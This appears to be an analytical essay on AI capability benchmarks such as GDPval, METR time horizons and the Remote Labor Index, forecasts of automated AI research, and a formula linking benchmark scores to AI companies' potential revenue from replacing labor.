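Patwardhan and colleagues described GDPval scores in 2025 as rising roughly linearly, which was fair at the time. OpenAI's score rose from 12.4% for GPT-4o to 38.8% for GPT-5 in about 15 months, or 1.8 points a month. At that pace, it would have reached about 53% in April 2026, but GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% that month. The score rose by almost six points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a pace that cannot last because it would take the score past 100% in July 2026.

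GDPval can't measure much of the progress since then, because scores in the 80s are probably close to its ceiling. The best Remote Labor Index score rose from about 4% to 41% in the seven months after April, a change that a forecaster watching only GDPval could not have seen. A GDPval score of 85% in 2030 could therefore come from a model no better than GPT-5.5 or from one that is far better.

### METR's time horizons

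METR has the same problem with its tests of software and research work. It reports a model's time horizon, usually the length of task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon in METR's original chart doubled every four months. METR has now added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

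An earlier forecast shows how fast AI capabilities are improving and how hard that progress is to predict. In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra predicted 24 hours because recent progress had been faster than that trend (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low.

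METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It was this wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. The top of the range is 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

The pace of AI progress is easier to measure than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of AI time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

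Even when the pace so far is well measured, the future shape of the curve remains uncertain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that people strongly disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

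### Whether METR's results apply to other work

A model's time horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how it will perform on freelance projects. Opus 4.6 has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and the median project in the Remote Labor Index takes a person 11.5 hours. If the estimate had applied to these projects, the model should have completed about half of them, but it completed 4.2%.

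Part of the reason is that a program can check most of METR's original tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Training also favors work that a program can check. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but rewarding it for choosing a good research direction is harder because the choice may take months to confirm.

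METR's new tasks include some of this harder work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation is perhaps closer to the work of a management consultant or a senior lawyer than fixing software is, because it also requires deciding what is worth doing.

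AI companies' records of their own work also show much shorter time horizons than METR's tests suggest. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared such records with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon inside OpenAI, which Naam put at about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's.

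Length seems to be only part of what makes research tasks hard. A 12-minute task is about a fifteenth as long as a three-hour one, but the success rate rises only from 46% to 80%. Many short tasks must fail for other reasons, much as short projects do on the Remote Labor Index.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, as some critics have told Naam. Researchers may give agents tasks that nobody could do, and may attempt harder work as agents improve. But impossible tasks would have to be very common to explain a 33-fold gap.

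METR's results are therefore most relevant to paid work with checkable answers, such as programming or reconciling accounts. They matter for other work mainly because models could speed up AI research, and faster research could improve models at everything.

### Forecasts with different definitions

The AI Futures Project expects that kind of acceleration soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI". In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern and was working toward an automated researcher.

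The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) has more direct questions about professional work. Its panel, polled in April and May, included AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects predictions about US employment.

| Source | Date | Exact milestone | Forecast or target |
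|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
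| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century |
| Metaculus | Continuously updated | Change in overall US employment | +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030, −4% by 2035 |

None of these is a forecast of the Remote Labor Index. A score of 90% in 2028 would be compatible even with the Forecasting Research Institute's dates, because the index covers projects with complete briefs, while the Institute's panel had to consider every mainly non-physical occupation. One occupation that is hard to automate could delay the panel's milestone for years.

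The employment forecasts are also compatible with very capable AI. One forecaster on Metaculus expects slow adoption to delay job losses in the short run, but adds that heavy users of AI could put competitive pressure on everyone else.

### Why the dates are 20 years apart

Different definitions explain little of the gap between 2027 and 2047, because the AI Futures Project's milestone, expected in 2027, is at least roughly as demanding as the later one. It requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals. "Virtually all tasks" allows exceptions that "every occupation" doesn't, but Lifland and colleagues also describe this AI as able to automate all white-collar work.

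Timing may explain some of the gap. When the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel, the best published Remote Labor Index score was about 4%, and METR had not yet estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That estimate surprised even the AI Futures Project, whose most aggressive model in August had given a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On a multiplicative scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, the figure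 Lifland and colleagues use. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and their dates for the superhuman researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate, and others on Anthropic's data or on workers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

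But one of their methods forecasts a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 even assuming that AI doesn't speed up its own research any further. It extends the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether models will soon get good at work that is hard to verify. Such work includes research taste and METR's evaluation-design task, on which models produced nothing useful. This is a good reason to doubt the 2027 forecast. But people judge every Remote Labor Index project, and Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the index, so fast progress isn't limited to work that a program can grade.

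The projects in the Remote Labor Index come with briefs that already specify what the client wants. So giving METR's evaluation-design task to the best models of 2027 would test the AI Futures Project's forecast better than another rise in the index would.

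## From replaced labor to AI company revenue

Even if forecasters knew when AI would complete 90% of Remote Labor Index projects, they would still need to estimate how much AI companies could charge for the work. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by about 2030. They could earn that much from replacing labor only if AI took over a large part of paid office work and customers paid a substantial fraction of the old wages for it.

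### What the companies earn and expect to earn

The firmest figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the amended filing that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

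OpenAI has not gone public, so most of its figures come from leaks. In early December 2026, several outlets reported that its growth had stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

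The $50 billion figure in these stories comes from a single *Wall Street Journal* article that cites anonymous sources, so the stories don't confirm one another. But OpenAI doesn't dispute the figure in its published replies, and points to growth in advertising, cybersecurity and business sales. Annualized revenue is also a loose measure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates it by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

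Two flat months may be a pause between popular models, since revenue had grown about 50% from the second quarter to the third. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. That model's stronger version, Astra, had the best GDPx score at the end of November, so leading on a hard test of professional work was not enough to make customers spend more.

The forecasts for 2030 are even less solid. Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, reports that Goldman Sachs analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to reach about $685 billion that year, including $586 billion from business customers. This estimate leaked while Goldman was helping to sell Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's internal forecasts, which also leaked, put its revenue at $190–200 billion in 2028. The data firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345–450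 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly in November 2025 that the company expected its revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Official |
| Anthropic, 2028 | $190–200 billion | Leaked company forecast |
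| Anthropic, 2030 | $345–450 billion | Revenue that would justify an earlier valuation |
| Anthropic, 2030 | $685 billion | Leaked forecast by a bank selling its shares |
| OpenAI, annualized, November 2026 | $50 billion | Leaked |
| OpenAI, 2030 | Hundreds of billions | Public statement by its chief executive |

Goldman's forecast for Anthropic's 2026 revenue looks reasonable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026) repeats a social media post that gives the bank's figure for 2026 as $52 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so it would need $18.8 billion in the last quarter to reach that figure. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $80 billion in October, which is $20 billion a quarter. The forecast for later years is much more speculative, because going from $52 billion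 in 2026 to $685 billion in 2030 would require growth of about 90% a year. OpenAI could go from $50 billion to $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, in the same four years with growth of 41% a year.

### How much of the revenue comes from agents

Revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives a rough idea of how much the company earns from agents. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth and said the agent's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic put the figure for the whole company at $14 billion when it raised money around that time (Willison, 2026), so Claude Code brought in about 18% of the total.

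Even this 18% doesn't measure labor-replacing revenue. Programmers who use Claude Code may keep their jobs, and other customers may use Anthropic's ordinary models to replace people without buying an agent product. The published figures don't separate labor-replacing revenue from the rest.

Some revenue clearly doesn't come from replacing workers. 虎嗅网 reports that advertising makes up about 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, and that ChatGPT has over 100 million paying users, many of whom presumably pay for personal use. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Outside experts think many of these customers were using Claude's answers to train competing models.

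### A formula for labor-replacing revenue

The argument from test scores to revenue multiplies five numbers:

revenue = W × s × a × e × p

W is the wage bill, s is the share of the work that resembles the tests, a is the share of that work that AI completes acceptably, and e is the share of employers who switch to AI, weighted by the wages they pay. The price share, p, is the price paid for AI work as a fraction of the wages it replaces.

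The table shows two cases based on the $3 trillion a year that people in GDPval's 44 occupations earn. The other factors are illustrative, not measured.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill (W) | $3 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Work that resembles the tests (s) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Completed acceptably (a) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Employers who switch (e) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Wages replaced | $180 billion | $360 billion |
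| Price share (p) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Revenue for AI developers | $36 billion | $180 billion |

Workers lose twice as much in the high case, but developers earn five times as much. The difference comes from the price share. A low share can make AI a poor business even when it replaces many people.

### The wage bill and the work that tests resemble

AI companies sell worldwide, while the $3 trillion covers only US workers in 44 occupations. Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth over $30 trillion a year, based on all the work that AI models could do, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, points out that this estimate counts human labor instead of software spending and is more than 12 times the revenue of the 191 technology companies in a broad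 US stock index.

The $30 trillion is the revenue a company would have with 100% of its market. If Anthropic values the work at what people now earn for it, the figure sets a, e and p to 1, meaning that AI would complete all the work, every employer would switch, and customers would pay as much as they pay people. Ramp's Ryan Stevens estimated three cents of AI spending per dollar of freelance labor. At that rate, replacing all $30 trillion of work would bring in $900 billion.

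A larger wage bill is still reasonable for a worldwide forecast. But foreign wages are often lower than American ones, and a client who pays a local bookkeeper $5 an hour won't pay an AI developer $20. Replacement could also shrink the wage bill, because people competing with cheap AI may accept lower pay. Developers would then be charging a fraction of a smaller amount.

An s of 0.4 is close to the 47% of working time that bankers, consultants and lawyers told Mercor they spend on core professional activities. It is probably too high for nurses, but it may be too low for office workers if AI also does their administrative work. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index can determine s, because it depends mostly on work that the tests leave out.

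### Acceptable work and employers who switch

A value of 0.5 for acceptable work would be cautious for 2030 if scores kept rising, since it is not far above Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and well below GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval. Raising the value to 0.9 would bring revenue to $65 billion in the low case and $324 billion in the high case.

But an employer has to pay someone to find out which half of the work is acceptable, and none of the models Epoch AI tested met its standard for an employee. A defender of the formula could reply that employers will learn which tasks suit AI and delegate only those, so AI's success rate on delegated work could be well above its average on a test.

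*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 enterprises each bring Anthropic over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. If that growth continues, a switching rate of 0.6 by 2030 might seem low.

However, companies can buy AI without switching to it. About half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. At that rate, a company with $10 billion of expenses would have paid Anthropic less than $10 million.

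Even so, these companies may have replaced many workers while spending little on AI. If the company with $10 billion of expenses paid three cents for AI per dollar of wages replaced, $10 million of AI could replace $333 million of wages, or over 3% of its expenses. The same $10 million could also pay for tools that replaced nobody. AI spending is therefore a poor measure of replaced labor unless the price share is also known.

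### Why the price share could be tiny

GPT-5 cost about $0.76 per GDPval task, compared with $361 for an expert. That is a price share of about 0.2%, so if AI replaced the whole $3 trillion at that price, developers would earn only about $6 billion a year. Even if customers also paid for two failed attempts for every success, annual revenue would be about $19 billion.

Newer models use much more computing on difficult work. Claude Fable 5 averaged $31 per task on AA-Briefcase. If a GDPval task cost that much, the price share would be about 9%, and replacing the whole $3 trillion would bring in $258 billion. In the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 runs, the budgets of $50 to $150 per Remote Labor Index project were 8–24% of the average price of $632.60. Those budgets were upper limits, and a developer can charge more or less than its computing costs. Still, the price share of a model that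 works for hours can be many times GPT-5's.

Ramp's estimate of three to five cents per dollar falls between these figures and has the advantage of coming from actual payments. At that rate, replacing all $3 trillion would bring in $90–150 billion. Freelance marketplaces may be unusual, though, because small writing jobs need little computing. Companies also probably made the cheap replacements first.

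### How competition pushes prices toward computing cost

A customer will pay up to the value of the work if only one company can do it. If two companies can do it equally well, they can undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of running the model.

Open-weight models make this competition harsher because anyone can download them, and any company with suitable chips can run them and sell access. The seller has to recover the cost of chips, electricity and staff, but not of training. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

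Suppose an employer who pays a person $361 per task can instead use a nearly free model that does 65% of the tasks acceptably or a paid model that does 85%. Either way, someone checks every result and a person redoes the failures. The paid model fails on 20 fewer tasks per 100, which saves the employer 0.20 × $361, or about $72 per task, so the employer won't pay more than $72 for an attempt. Since the paid model replaces 85% of the labor, worth $307 per task, its price share can be at most 72/307, or about 24%.

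In general, if the paid model succeeds on a share a of the tasks and the free rival on a share b:

maximum price share = (a − b)/a = 1 − b/a

| Paid model's success rate | Free rival's success rate | Maximum price share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 85% | 65% | 24% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% |

The price share depends on how far the best model is ahead of cheap ones, so a high score alone won't support a high price. If the leading model succeeds 50% of the time, the high case's price share of 0.5 requires that cheap rivals succeed at most 25% of the time. If every developer's models eventually do nearly all the work acceptably, AI could replace an enormous amount of labor while developers earn little from it.

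The lead can currently be large. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of Remote Labor Index projects, compared with 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. If Astra were free, this lead would support a price share of about 50%. But Fable 5.2's score was almost double the best score from six weeks earlier, so a competitor might close the gap just as quickly.

### High prices discourage switching

The cost of checking limits the price share even without competitors. In the high case, AI completes half the work at a price share of 0.5, so the customer pays the developer about $90 per task. At GDPval's average costs, checking adds $86, and redoing the failed half adds about $181. The total is $357, compared with $361 if a person does everything. An employer is unlikely to reorganize an office to save $4 per task, but the high case assumes that employers paying 60% of the wages do so.

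At the low case's price share of 0.2, the same employer saves $58 per task, a much better reason to switch. Yet the low case assumes little switching, while the high case assumes a lot at a high price, although a lower price should normally bring in more customers.

The high case is more plausible if models improve, mainly because better scores leave enough savings for developers and employers to share. With 85% of the work acceptable and a price share of 0.5, the employer saves $67 per task, and developers earn $306 billion. Cheaper checking would also help.

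### What could keep prices high

Anthropic's accounts so far show only mild pressure on prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue per dollar spent on computing at the end of 2025 but more than $2 in the second quarter of 2026, so competition had not yet pushed its prices down to its costs. If competition did so, and all of that computing served customers, the same amount of use would bring in about half as much revenue.

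Costly mistakes could keep prices high in some fields. If a better model prevents one additional $30,000 error per thousand tasks, it is worth $30 more per task. This matters much more to a law firm or a hospital than to a shop that wants a poster.

A chip shortage would also help, because whoever runs an open-weight model has to rent the same scarce machines. Anthropic says computing costs significantly more under short-term commitments than under its multiyear deals. But expensive computing would mostly raise the developer's costs along with its price. The shortage could also turn into a surplus. Tully reports that 70% of Anthropic's $630 billion in computing contracts are non-cancellable, and a company that has already paid for its machines has a reason to accept almost any price above the cost of electricity.

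Customers might also stay with a familiar supplier because moving their data and procedures would be inconvenient, but this protection looks weak so far. Fried notes that many Anthropic customers pay by usage without multiyear commitments. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6.2's share of developer spending was 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. Alex Brunicki, an investor quoted in Nolan's August article, expects pressure on Anthropic from industry-specific models that companies build on cheaper open-source systems.

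The price share in 2030 will probably vary a lot by type of work. For routine documents that many models can produce, it could easily be below 5%. A share of 20–50% seems plausible only where one or two models are far ahead or where mistakes are very expensive.

### What the targets require

Dividing each revenue target by the price share gives the amount of labor AI would have to replace if all the revenue came from replacing labor. The table uses $200 billion both for Anthropic's leaked 2028 forecast and for the low end of OpenAI's expectation. For Goldman's forecast, it uses only the part that comes from business customers.

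| Annual revenue | As a share of $3 trillion | Wages replaced if p = 0.2 | Wages replaced if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion (Anthropic in 2028, or OpenAI in 2030) | 7% | $1 trillion | $400 billion |
| $345–450 billion (Anthropic, to justify the earlier valuation) | 12–15% | $1.7–2.3 trillion | $690–900 billion |
| $586 billion (Anthropic, Goldman's business revenue) | 20% | $2.9 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

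At a price share of 0.2, Anthropic would have to replace nearly all the labor in GDPval's occupations to meet Goldman's forecast. At Ramp's rate of five cents per dollar, even $200 billion in revenue would require replacing $4 trillion in wages, more than workers in those occupations earn.

The high case assumes that AI replaces $360 billion of wages. Earning $200 billion from that would take a price share of 0.56. Earning Goldman's figure of $586 billion would take a price share of 1.63, which means customers would pay AI developers 63% more than they had paid the workers. If AI did all the test-like work acceptably and every employer switched, it would replace $1.2 trillion of wages, and earning Goldman's figure would still take a price share of about 0.49.

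If half the revenue came from customers outside the United States, AI companies would need to replace only half as much in US wages to reach their targets. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the makers of open-weight models would all be trying to replace the same workers, and two companies can't both count the same accountant's salary toward their targets.

### Where the money might come from

People who expect broad replacement have the best explanation of how AI revenue could outgrow the software industry. Fried quotes an analyst who estimates that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. Goldman forecasts revenue for Anthropic alone equal to nearly 40% of that. Brunicki argues that when Claude does the work from start to finish, its market is essentially the labor market for that work. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores supports this view, because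 the index tests whole projects, which are what clients buy. The view's weakness is the price share, because if AI can do the work everywhere, many competing models can do it.

SemiAnalysis instead expects most of the first trillion dollars to come from a few fields, such as chip design. This avoids much of the price problem, because customers in those fields will pay for a small lead. The S-1 gives this forecast some support. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and about 250 customers pay it at least $10 million a year. However, large customers may resell Claude inside their own products, so a few big accounts could represent millions of ordinary users.

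Revenue could also come mainly from assisting workers. This fits the present evidence best, since most large companies spend very little of their budgets on AI and still employ the people who use it. For Anthropic to earn $200 billion from tools, it would need the equivalent of about 13% of today's enterprise software spending, which is ambitious but doesn't require mass layoffs. It seems much less likely that tools alone could bring in $586 billion, unless businesses spent far more on software than they do now.

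Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In the formula, *a* could then approach 1 while *e* stayed low for years, though probably not in freelance work. Companies have to decide who answers for mistakes, change their procedures and often wait for contracts to end. Anthropic's twelvefold increase in large customers shows that companies can buy AI quickly, but not that they can reorganize around it quickly.

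These views can all be partly right, for different kinds of work. Cheap models might replace freelance writers, while chip designers keep their jobs and their employers pay high prices for the best model. AI companies would then earn most of their revenue from the designers' employers, even though most of the lost work would be freelance writing.

### Revenue without replaced labor

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue is already about $130 billion, based on the leaked and estimated figures. That is more than three times the revenue the low case gives for replacing $180 billion of wages. Evidence of replaced labor so far is mostly confined to freelancers, so the companies appear to be earning revenue from uses other than replacing workers.

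Much of this could be new demand. When computing got cheaper, businesses also ran calculations that nobody had paid for before. Similarly, a company can use an AI agent that costs $31 per attempt to check every contract it has signed, a job that would never have been worth hiring lawyers to do. Some spending may not produce much value. Willison repeats an anonymous account of a company that spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits for its employees.

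Reaching a revenue target would therefore not prove that AI had replaced labor. Suppose the small accounting firm keeps all six accountants and buys AI to offer monthly forecasts to clients who used to get only annual accounts. A second firm spends the same amount on AI and lets one accountant go. The developer would earn the same revenue from both firms, and the difference would appear only in their payrolls.
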